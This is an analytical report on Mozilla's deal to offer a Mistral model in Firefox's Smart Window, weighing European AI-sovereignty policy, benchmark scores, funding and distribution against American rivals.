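A convincing test would separate fluency from local knowledge. Suppose a shopper asks in French how long the legal guarantee on new headphones lasts. A model could reply in perfect French with the manufacturer's one-year warranty and miss the two-year guarantee that French law gives consumers. French speakers could put a few hundred questions like this to all the models in Smart Window and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could repeat some of the questions in Breton or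 Occitan to test the claim about regional languages.

Until someone publishes results like these, it is reasonable to expect competent French from Mistral Small 4, but not better French than from Gemini or Qwen.

### Open parts or European owners

Someone could accept that Smart Window fails most of these tests and still argue that the deal protects users, because the ability to replace a supplier matters more than the supplier's nationality. A foreign company could buy Mistral and raise its prices or close its European servers. Any protection that depended only on Mistral's French ownership would end with the sale, but people with copies of Mistral Small 4 could keep using them.

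Mensch has made a similar argument to businesses. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, reported his warning that closed AI suppliers gain "immense leverage" over customers who share their data and come to depend on them. She noted that his advice leads conveniently to Mistral's products, and that he gave no evidence for his suggestion that suppliers use what they learn to choose which customers to compete with. His basic point about leverage is still sound, because a customer who can take the same model elsewhere can more easily refuse a price rise.

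Mozilla also thinks of sovereignty in terms of choice. In announcing their partnership in March, Mozilla and Mila wrote that AI should give "people, institutions, and nations real choices". Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, added that Canada could lead on AI sovereignty and that Mozilla would help. An American organisation could hardly offer this help if nationality decided whether AI is sovereign.

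The Commission partly agrees. Its 2025 framework gives a 15% weight each to technology sovereignty, which includes open licences, and strategic sovereignty, which includes ownership. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act also has an "open source first" principle for public purchasing, according to Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

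Very few Firefox users will ever run a 119-billion-parameter model, but they can benefit indirectly from Mozilla's ability to change hosts. If a host raises its price or fails, Mozilla can move Mistral Small 4 to another one, and users may not notice. They still depend on Mozilla, though, unless they are willing to connect a model themselves or change browser.

Open weights also preserve access to today's model but do little to guarantee a good one in the future. A copy of Mistral Small 4 will still work in 2028 but will probably be far behind newer models. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, Europeans would need a company like Mistral to keep producing new models. European ownership is therefore more valuable for securing future models than for protecting people who use Smart Window now.

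The argument from openness also gives little reason to prefer Mistral, because it applies equally to Qwen and gpt-oss-120B. If Mozilla had mainly wanted Smart Window's models to be replaceable, it would have done better to keep OpenAI's open-weight model and replace Google's closed model with Mistral's.

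## What European governments want, and whether a consumer product serves it

European governments mostly want AI that ministries, hospitals and companies could keep using if relations with the United States broke down. Their policies have four main aims: more computing capacity, public purchasing that reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, stronger European companies and wider use of AI. Putting a French model in Firefox would contribute a little to the last two aims and nothing to the first two.

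### The Commission's June 2026 proposals

The European Commission published a technology sovereignty package on 3 June 2026. It contains two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others "for the technologies that keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

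American companies have more than 70% of the EU's cloud market, and the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, according to Commission figures reported in Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*. The Commission's figures also show that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly American.

Most of the money in the package is meant for computing capacity. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for semiconductors, €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres), and €2 billion for open source. These are mostly amounts the Commission hopes to raise, and open source would get less than half a percent of the total. In July the Commission also invited bids for up to seven gigafactories,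 supported by €10 billion of public funding, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026).

The timetable for expanding data centres has already loosened. In March Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the coming law would aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030 (Virkkunen (2026), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). The European Parliament's summary of the June proposal gives a target of five to seven years, which means 2031 at the earliest. Putting Mistral in Firefox adds no capacity and uses some, possibly outside Europe.

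The second aim is to use governments' buying power. Under the draft law, member states would assess the risks of depending on foreign suppliers, and public bodies would choose cloud services by level of sovereignty. Blancato notes that only about 1% of public-sector data, in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure, would need the strictest level. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission could also buy cloud services centrally and resell them to public bodies.

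According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures* (2026), the draft also includes a preference margin. Such a margin generally lets a public buyer choose a favoured bid that costs somewhat more. If the margin were 10%, for example, a favoured bid of €108 million could beat a non-favoured bid of €100 million. This could help Mistral win government contracts, but it does not affect a free browser feature that people choose for themselves.

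Wider use of AI sounds closer to what Firefox offers. In August von der Leyen told French employers that European businesses were adopting AI about as fast as American ones and now needed to "scale up", but she was talking about industry. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, but doesn't list consumer assistants.

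Ordinary Europeans may not need much encouragement to use AI. The National reported that 70% to 80% of them use American models. If that is roughly right, most already use AI, and the shortfall is in their use of European models. Firefox could help a little with that, but if a policy aims only to get more people using AI, American models serve it just as well.

### Public money for Mistral

The Commission supported Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the company's funding round in September, eight days before the Firefox announcement. The Commission set up the fund, worth roughly €5 billion, so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. The Swedish investment firm EQT manages the fund.

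When EQT announced the investment in Mistral, it said the fund was meant to ensure that strategic technology companies "can scale with meaningful European capital supporting them". The money is for frontier research, infrastructure and international growth. When the Commission chose EQT in May, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner for start-ups and research, had also said that Europe's competitiveness depended on scaling its own innovation "with our own capital", according to EQT (2026).

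The fund therefore invested mainly to keep a company it considers strategic supplied with European money. It did not give consumer reach as a reason, although a browser deal that starts in North America could count as international growth. The fund only partly achieved its aim of replacing foreign capital, because Samsung co-led the same round. Samsung and the fund were both first-time investors in Mistral, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

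In November, the European Investment Bank Group announced that investors and seven EU countries, not including France, would put more than €10 billion into growing companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026).

The French government has backed Mistral in other ways. Baba Aissa reported in June that a state plan and the joke about Le Chaton Fat had put the company in the spotlight. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) reports that President Macron has made Mistral a symbol of French innovation, but that critics see a gap between the political rhetoric and the reality.

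The French state could help Mistral more by buying its products than by promoting them. If it gave Vibe to all 5.7 million public servants, that would be more than forty times the roughly 130,000 people in France who, by the earlier estimate, might use Mistral through Firefox.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June, nine days after the Commission published its package, Europeans lost access to two of the most capable American models. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days before. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down immediately for all users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press report.

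The government was worried about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to find software vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Fable 5 became widely available again on 30 June, after 18 days, but Anthropic restored the more powerful Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for a while, at the administration's request.

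In presenting the June package, Virkkunen said she wanted to make sure that suppliers of critical services do not hold a "kill switch" over European data, according to The Next Web's *EU tech sovereignty package* (2026). She was speaking mainly about cloud services. The Anthropic order showed how quickly a cutoff could also happen with AI models, even for reasons unrelated to Europe, and customers of a closed model have no copy to fall back on.

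The immediate damage was probably small, because hardly anyone could have built a product around models that were a few days old. A similar order against a model that European hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much more serious.

A consumer assistant does little to protect against this. The table compares three users in France under an order like the one in June and under two hypothetical orders.

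| US action | Someone using Mistral in Smart Window | A company running Mistral Small 4 on its own servers | A company using a closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars foreigners from that closed model | No effect | No effect | Loses the model |
| Stops Mozilla from serving France | Loses Smart Window | No effect | No effect |
| Stops exports of AI chips to Europe | Depends on where the model runs | Keeps its machines but may struggle to add more | No effect if the model runs in the United States |

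The company that runs its own copy of the model is safest, because the weights are open and the servers are its own. It would have both even if Mistral had never made a deal with Mozilla.

Smart Window users were hardly at risk in June, because the order covered none of the models the assistant offered at the time, which came from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. The people who were affected had wanted a frontier model, and Mistral Small 4, one of Mistral's cheaper models, could not have replaced it for demanding work.

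### Whether governments should care what people use at home

There is still a case that Europe needs its AI companies to reach consumers. Several people have argued for parts of it, but no one seems to have set it out in full for the Firefox deal.

When Macron urged people to use Le Chat instead of ChatGPT, he relied on the argument that habits are hard to change. Web search provides some support for this, since many people keep using the search engine they started with. If the same is true of assistants, Europeans who get used to American ones now may be hard to win over later. But people who get used to an assistant in Firefox may become attached to Smart Window rather than Mistral.

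Mistral and Mozilla argued in September that many European languages matter little to a large American company's profits, so a European supplier may have more reason to support them well. This would benefit the public if Mistral's models were better in those languages, but neither company has shown that they are.

Governments also have a more political reason to want a consumer product, which is public legitimacy. The Commission promised that its package would widen the choice of technology for citizens as well as for businesses and public administrations. A French model in a familiar browser is more visible to the public than a procurement framework, and voters may be more willing to support spending billions on data centres if they can use something the spending produced.

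Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, makes the argument about revenue. He told Politico that Europe needs to "capture the value that lies in the technology" (Constantin 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). His example was software engineering, where some of the money companies used to spend on engineers' salaries now goes to AI models. Without European models, that money goes to the United States.

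That makes sense for business spending, but Firefox involves far smaller sums. The higher estimate of Mozilla's yearly bill for Mistral Small 4 was $1.1 million, or a little under €1 million. Even if Mistral received all of it, that would be about 1/280,000 of what the EU spends on IT each year.

The opposing case is that more consumer use of Mistral would not protect the services that governments fear losing. Virkkunen worries about critical services, and von der Leyen about hospitals and power grids. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said the EU had begun to take sovereignty more seriously but "hasn't managed to effectively reduce its dependencies on the ground" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

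Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, made a similar complaint in the same article. She said Europeans know they need their own infrastructure but behave as if they have to advance through Big Tech. Mozilla is much smaller than the companies she had in mind, but the Firefox deal follows the pattern because a European supplier is reaching Europeans through an American company's product.

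The second case is stronger as long as governments mainly fear being cut off. Consumer reach would matter more if it brought Mistral enough money or data to train much better models, but the Firefox deal brings it no data and probably very little money. The best remaining argument for consumer reach is user habit, but that depends on Smart Window having far more users than it is likely to have soon.

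### Should Europe build frontier models at all?

On 16 September, the day Mozilla and Mistral announced their deal, von der Leyen gave her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She said "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir called this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence. Von der Leyen also wanted to bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most powerful models.

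Mensch replied on 15 October in a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender". He called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" that would make Europe economically dependent to an unprecedented degree. He argued that Europe made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available.

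Five days later he told a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that applications built on American or Chinese models would give it a "big trade balance problem". Kutylowski agreed, saying Europe needs "the whole value chain of AI".

Constantin reported that the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, agreed with von der Leyen that Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. Europe has large industries with plenty of data, and a manufacturer that uses the best available model well may gain more than its country would by paying for a weaker one.

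Both sides have commercial interests. Mensch was raising more capital while he warned against giving up, and a company that builds software on other companies' models benefits from being free to pick the best one. But the events of June support Mensch's case, because a strategy of using other countries' frontier models works only while those countries allow it. The weakness in his case is that Europe could spend heavily on its own models and still end up with ones that its companies don't want to use.

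Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, took a middle position. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep an advantage in applying AI, but does not need to win the race to build ever larger models. That view seems the most defensible, because a country that can train good models, even if not the best ones, can switch to them in an emergency and judge what foreign suppliers are selling.

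The Firefox deal fits von der Leyen's side of this dispute better than Mensch's. Mistral Small 4 is a useful, inexpensive model in an everyday product, and the deal doesn't depend on Mistral reaching the frontier. Mensch fears that Europe will build applications on American models. In Firefox, an American company has built the application on a European model, but it still decides who can use that model and which model they see first.

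### Browser choice screens

If governments want more Europeans to use European assistants, they could change how people choose an assistant. The EU has already tried this with browsers. The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, makes Apple and Google show phone users in the EU a list of browsers and ask them to pick one. Previously, most people used Safari or Chrome, whichever came with the phone.

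Firefox gained users from the change. PC Gamer's figure of 6 million additional users would be about 3% of Firefox's worldwide total. That total has hardly changed since 2021, so the European gain may have made up for losses elsewhere. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people would have installed Firefox anyway.

The new users on phones can't use Smart Window there. The Act does not require Microsoft to show a browser choice screen on Windows, because the Commission decided in February 2024 not to apply the Act's rules to Edge. Someone who picked Firefox on an iPhone may later install it on a laptop, but without a choice screen to prompt them.

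The Act could in principle do the same for AI. Its rule on choice screens covers virtual assistants as well as browsers and search engines, but only those the Commission has designated. The first list of designated services, in September 2023, included no assistants. The June 2026 package deals with chips, cloud services, open source and energy, and does not propose a choice screen for AI assistants.

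A screen like that on phones could help Mistral more than the Firefox deal, because people who picked Mistral would get Vibe and become the company's own customers. But Mistral ranks sixth in the EU by Deda's figures, so a list of five might leave it out.

Even a place on the list might not bring many users. Asking people to choose a search engine barely helped Bing in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and ChatGPT may now be as familiar as Google was then. Still, 6 million people chose Firefox this way, which suggests that a lesser-known product can win a useful number of users, though Firefox had been around for two decades.

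### Firefox Enterprise

Mozilla appealed more directly to governments' concerns on 12 October, when it introduced Firefox Enterprise for organisations with strict security and legal requirements. According to Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise*, the browser comes with a management console that an organisation can run on its own infrastructure. IT staff use the console to set browser policies, control how data moves through the browser and decide how employees may use AI.

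Mozilla had avoided the phrase "sovereign AI" when it announced the Mistral deal to consumers, but it discussed sovereignty at length in its pitch to institutions. It argued that the debate had largely overlooked the browser, where employees log in, handle sensitive data and open AI tools. It also noted that Gecko, the software Firefox uses to display web pages, is the only major browser engine developed outside Google and Apple.

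Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, said that choice is an illusion if every option relies on the same underlying technology. This is a good argument for having more than one browser engine. It also applies to Smart Window, whose three built-in models all reach users through Mozilla's servers.

Firefox Enterprise suits European governments' aims better than Smart Window does. A ministry could control the console and its data, and Firefox's open-source code fits the Commission's preference for open-source software in public purchasing. But Mozilla is an American company, which would count against it under the stricter ownership rules the Commission has proposed for cloud services.

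A ministry could go further and run Mistral Small 4 on its own servers. If Firefox Enterprise supports the custom models that Smart Window already accepts, employees could then ask about confidential documents without sending them to Mozilla or an American cloud company. Mistral could sell the ministry set-up and support, as it already does for business customers.

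## Mistral's position against American model providers

Mistral trails OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in model capability, financial resources and reach. The Firefox deal mainly affects reach. It might add half a million users, while Mistral's largest rivals have hundreds of millions.

### Capability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October with harder tests, and the table uses only scores from the new version.

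| Model | Maker | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | $2.06 | 15 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 5 | $1.04 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | 4 | $0.04 | 1.7 |

The Mistral figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a late-November comparison of the company's models, and the Anthropic figures come from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, also from November. The OpenAI and Google scores are about a month older and may understate how far ahead those companies are now.

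Scores from before 27 October don't belong in this table because the tests have since become harder. Small 4 scored 20 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, which used an earlier version of the index. An early release of Large 4 scored 38, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). The same release now scores 25 because of the harder tests, so comparing its old 38 with Fable 5.2's 65 would make Mistral look much closer than it is.

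Small 4, the model in Firefox, came out on 16 March 2026. Mistral designed it to replace three separate lines of models, for reasoning, images and coding. Customers can adjust how much it reasons before answering. It needs little computation for its size because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them, about 6.5 billion parameters in all, for each token.

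Mistral Small 4's score of 4 equals the median for the open-weight models of 40 to 150 billion parameters that Artificial Analysis compares it with. Its input price of $0.15 per million tokens is half the median, and it finishes a task in 1.7 minutes, compared with a median of 4.6. Medium 3.5 scores only one point higher than Small 4 and costs 26 times as much per task.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's main release since the Firefox deal is Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, 商傳媒 reported. Mistral released an early version on 6 October and the weights of an improved version at the end of the month. The improved version scores only one point higher on the index, but each task costs half as much and takes 15 minutes instead of 25.

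Mistral has not replaced Small 4. It was still the newest small model on Artificial Analysis' list in late November, so Firefox users are not using an outdated version. Large 4 costs about fifty times as much per task, so it is an unlikely choice for a free browser assistant.

Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, but open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek beat it on the older index (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). On the new index, DeepSeek and Z.ai had the best models with published weights, with scores of 32.

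Mistral makes a stronger claim for coding. In its announcement of the weights, Mistral called Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding". The evidence is mixed:

- On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a change, Mistral reported 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark with its own set-up and got 28% for a version of the DeepSeek model. Results from different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but a lead of 0.4 points is too small to settle anything.
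- In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to each of three Chinese models, by margins between 56–44 and 64–36. They preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 by 78–22.

The claim about security is weaker. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral considers Large 4 the best open model for cyber defence as well as coding. But the model comes third in Mistral's own chart of a cybersecurity skills index, with 51%, behind DeepSeek's model at 57% and Xiaomi's at 56%.

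American companies also compete on price. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35, nine points more than Large 4, and costs $0.98 per task, less than half the cost of Large 4. A customer who only wants the most capability per dollar would therefore have little reason to choose Large 4. Customers would choose it for benefits that an index doesn't measure, such as being able to keep a copy of the model.

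### Why a small model can be good enough for Firefox

Summarising a web page is much easier than most of what the index measures. One of its nine tests consists of 40 research-level physics questions, which were left after Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved every time. When a model summarises a page, the facts are already in the prompt, and it mostly has to pick out the important ones and state them plainly. Mozilla's engineers had found an earlier Mistral Small roughly level with Gemini on pages of ordinary length.

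Without its reasoning mode, Small 4 also starts to answer much sooner than Fable 5.2 does at its highest effort. Small 4 takes about 1.6 to 3.4 seconds, depending on which of Artificial Analysis' measurements one uses, while Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes. By then, someone who asked whether an article was worth reading could have read much of it. O'Shei (2026) argued in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that a model this slow suits work people can leave running, such as searching for proofs or going through legal documents overnight. He advised developers to call such models only when a cheaper one fails. His figures are for the highest effort setting, and large models answer faster at lower ones.

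Cost matters most to a company that gives the assistant away. The comparison of six headphone pages costs about a fifth of a cent with Small 4 at list price. With Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, it would cost about 12 cents, even without any hidden reasoning. If 500,000 people each asked for 1,000 comparisons a year, Mozilla would pay $1.1 million with Small 4 and about $62 million with Fable 5.2, which is more than a tenth of its estimated income from search.

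Small 4 competes with the inexpensive models that Google and Alibaba supply for the same menu. Fable 5.2 is not a realistic candidate for this job.

Small 4's weakness on hard tasks could start to matter as Mozilla adds features. A mistake in a summary is annoying, but a model that fills in a form has to get every field right, and an early error in a long task can spoil everything after it. Several of the index's tests involve such long tasks. If Smart Window takes on tasks like these, Mozilla may need a stronger model, which it could get from any of its suppliers.

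### Money

On 8 September 2026, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion in its Series D, its fourth major funding round, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round. According to Mistral, no European technology company had raised more in a single sale of shares. The valuation includes the new money, so the round's investors together bought at most about a seventh of the company.

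A year earlier, Mistral had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, as Stanciuc noted. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) also noted the near doubling.

This is a lot of money by European standards but not by American ones. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is more than seventy times Mistral's valuation of about $24 billion. The two figures measure slightly different things, since stock market investors set Anthropic's value every day and a small group of investors negotiated Mistral's once, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

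Mistral is also much smaller by revenue. Mensch said in February 2026 that its annual recurring revenue, the current rate of income projected over a full year, had passed $400 million. Anthropic put its own annualised revenue that month at $14 billion, about 35 times as much. Mensch expected Mistral's to exceed $1 billion by the end of the year.

Mistral serves more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, and operates in 20 countries. If those companies had accounted for all of the $400 million, each would have paid an average of about $3.2 million a year. The actual average is lower because smaller customers pay Mistral too. Even at the higher estimate of $1.1 million, Mozilla's bill would make it a fairly ordinary customer and add less than 0.3% to Mistral's February revenue.

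### Distribution

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have published user numbers for their assistants. These numbers are at least several months old, and the current ones are probably higher.

| Assistant | Users | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 900 million a week | February 2026 |
| Gemini app | More than 750 million a month | February 2026 |
| Microsoft's Copilots | More than 150 million a month | October 2025 |

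Microsoft's total covers all its Copilots, including tools for office workers and programmers. Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users.

OpenAI built most of its audience by getting people to seek out ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft can also put an assistant into products that people already have:

- **Chrome.** In September 2025 Google began giving desktop users in the United States a Gemini button in the browser, with no subscription needed. Gemini can answer questions about the open page and compare several tabs, much as Smart Window does.
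- **Edge.** Microsoft puts a Copilot button in the browser's toolbar. In July 2025 it added an optional Copilot Mode, which can take all of a user's open tabs into account.
- **Windows.** Copilot has its own app, and since 2024 many new laptops have had a Copilot key on the keyboard.
- **Phones.** Google has been replacing its older voice assistant with Gemini on Android. On Samsung's Galaxy phones since the S25, holding down the side button opens Gemini. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would also underlie a new version of Siri, the iPhone's assistant.

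Mistral owns no browser, operating system or phone, so it has to persuade people to install Vibe or another company to include its models. Firefox is a natural partner because it is the best-known browser not owned by a company with a large AI business. But Chrome has about ten times Firefox's share of desktop browsing, and Google can promote Gemini there without another company's agreement.

Anthropic's growth suggests that Mistral may not need a consumer channel. Like Mistral, Anthropic doesn't own a major browser or phone platform, and most of its revenue has come from businesses. It became worth more than a trillion dollars because companies would pay a lot for its models. If Mistral wants to grow in the same way, the 39-point gap between Large 4 and Fable 5.2 is a bigger problem than the number of Firefox users.

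### Samsung's phones

Samsung could in principle give Mistral far more reach than Mozilla can. It told Reuters in January 2026 that it aimed to have its Galaxy AI features, which rely heavily on Gemini, on 800 million devices by the end of the year. If 1% of those devices had someone using a Mistral model, that would be eight million people, compared with 6.6 million in the most generous estimate for Firefox.

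Nothing suggests that the investment brought Mistral such a place. Mistral didn't mention phones or any other Samsung device in its funding announcement, and described its backers as companies that could help it bring AI into industry. Samsung has other reasons to invest. It makes memory chips, which AI data centres need in large quantities, and it could use Mistral's models in its own factories. A phone deal could still follow, but Mistral would have to compete with Google, which supplies Samsung with both Android and Gemini.

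### Whether Mistral will catch up within months

Mensch gave the most optimistic account of Mistral's prospects on the radio station France Inter on 8 October, two days after the first release of Large 4. He said Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He called Large 4 a technological leap, said Mistral had trained it with far more computing power than before, and promised big improvements in mathematics in the coming months.

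Large 4 scores 26, far above the 5 scored by Mistral's own Medium 3.5. Mistral reported that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, from 28% to 41%.

The American companies are also improving. The top score on Artificial Analysis's new index was 58 when the index launched on 27 October, and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had raised it seven points to 65. Large 4 gained one point between its early and finished versions.

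"A few months behind" could also mean either that Mistral will reach the current level of American models in a few months, or that it will have caught up with them by then. The first is possible but would be fast, and Mistral would still be behind because the American models would have improved in the meantime. The second seems unlikely, because Mistral would have to improve faster than its American competitors for a sustained period, with much less money. Mensch has an obvious interest in telling customers and investors otherwise.

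The Firefox deal barely affects Mistral's position against American model providers. Mozilla chose a six-month-old Mistral model that was never near the frontier, and the deal gives Mistral no training data and little money.

### Whether Mistral needs a different market

A June column in *Le Monde Informatique*, *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, took the opposite view. Adapted from an article by Matt Asay in *Computerworld*, it described Mistral as far behind in the race to build language models, especially since the release of Claude Mythos. Asay admitted that he hadn't thought about the company for a year. He wrote that Mistral would not be the one to bet on if the market were only a contest to build the biggest and most versatile model.

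But he thought Mistral might not need to win that contest. Companies expect security, predictability and control from their other software, and he expected them to eventually demand the same from AI. It could then sell them software for connecting and managing models without depending on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Mistral's Studio platform already keeps a register of a company's AI models, agents, data and workflows.

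Asay wasn't a neutral observer. He became interested in Mistral because Brian Hall, who had once hired him at Amazon's cloud business, had just joined as head of marketing. His argument is still reasonable, and Mistral's customer list suggests that some large companies want what he describes. His assessment of the models is a little out of date because he wrote before Large 4. Mistral has since become competitive with the better Chinese open models in coding, though it remains far behind the best closed ones.

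The new market Asay had in mind was businesses, but the Firefox deal still shows how his idea works in practice. Mozilla built the layer that connects users to several models, and Mistral supplies one of those models, which Mozilla can replace. If the money in AI is in controlling that layer, as Asay suggests, Mozilla is in a stronger position than Mistral.

### A Western supplier of open models

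In an interview the day after the funding announcement, Paul Murphy, the first investor to join Mistral's board, called the company "uniquely positioned" to be a Western counterpart to China's open-weight developers (Butcher, 2026, *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned” as a Western counterpart*). He said people misunderstand Mistral when they treat it as Europe's answer to OpenAI. Murphy argued that large companies care most about whether a model solves their problem, and also about false answers, delays and the price of tokens. He said that for many of their uses, "you actually don't need to be at the frontier".

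He also insisted that Mistral had chosen this course, saying it could have raised another €10 billion to chase the best American models but that this was not its strategy. As an early investor, he has good reason to describe second place as a choice, and the company's own statements partly contradict him. Mistral said the new money would greatly expand its frontier research, and a month later Mensch promised to catch up.

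Murphy's description of the market is better supported than his account of Mistral's intentions. In Mistral's published results, American open-weight models are far behind Large 4. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 41% for Large 4. A company that wants to run a strong model on its own servers but won't use a Chinese one may well find Mistral the best option. Some American organisations seem interested too. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, tested Large 4 on finding security flaws in code and praised the freedom to adapt it and to control where the data goes. Mistral published those comments in its own announcement, so they are hardly independent.

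Murphy argued that Mistral's models were relatively efficient to deploy, whereas some Chinese models needed huge amounts of memory. That is still fair for Small 4, but Large 4 has a trillion parameters and needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory even when compressed, so it has much the same drawback as those Chinese models.

The main limit on this strategy is that it depends on customers avoiding Chinese models. Customers who don't mind them can get higher-scoring open-weight models from DeepSeek or Z.ai. Mistral's natural customers are therefore governments, banks, defence contractors and others with legal or political reasons to be wary of Chinese models. Nolan reported that Mistral was also pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models. The US order against Anthropic's models in June made that worry much easier to understand.

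The Firefox deal fits Murphy's account better than the other two. Mozilla picked an inexpensive open-weight model that was good enough for the job, even though it was behind the frontier. But Mozilla was not looking to replace Chinese AI, since it kept offering Alibaba's Qwen.

### Models or data centres

Mistral is also spending heavily on computing, and wants one gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Europe by 2030. It rents out computing power and runs other companies' models as well as its own. Critics say it is turning into a data-centre business, which takes a lot of capital, competes with much larger companies, and uses money that could go into research. They also argue that Mistral would have less need to host Chinese models if it were confident in its own.

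Murphy replies that customers are asking for exactly this, because governments and large companies want control over where their data is stored and someone has to provide the machines. He expects trained models to become interchangeable, with more of the value coming from adapting them and building products on them. He therefore sees no reason to stop customers from using another company's model when it works better. He also thinks lenders can pay for much of the construction, and that energy and suitable sites will be harder to find than money.

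The reply is stronger on customers than on risk. A gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars, including chips, so Mistral would have to borrow several times the roughly €6 billion it has raised since 2023, and would owe that money even if too few customers came.

Mistral also needs to become more reliable as a host. Almost 30% of the requests that Artificial Analysis sent to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model on Mistral's service, failed because of errors, timeouts or usage limits. The failure rate for Small 4 was under 3%. Heavy testing may have triggered some of those limits, but a bank would not accept a failure rate anywhere near 30%.

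Firefox could help fill Mistral's data centres only if Mozilla's requests run there, which neither company has confirmed. Even then, about a million dollars of inference a year would make no noticeable difference to a project on this scale.
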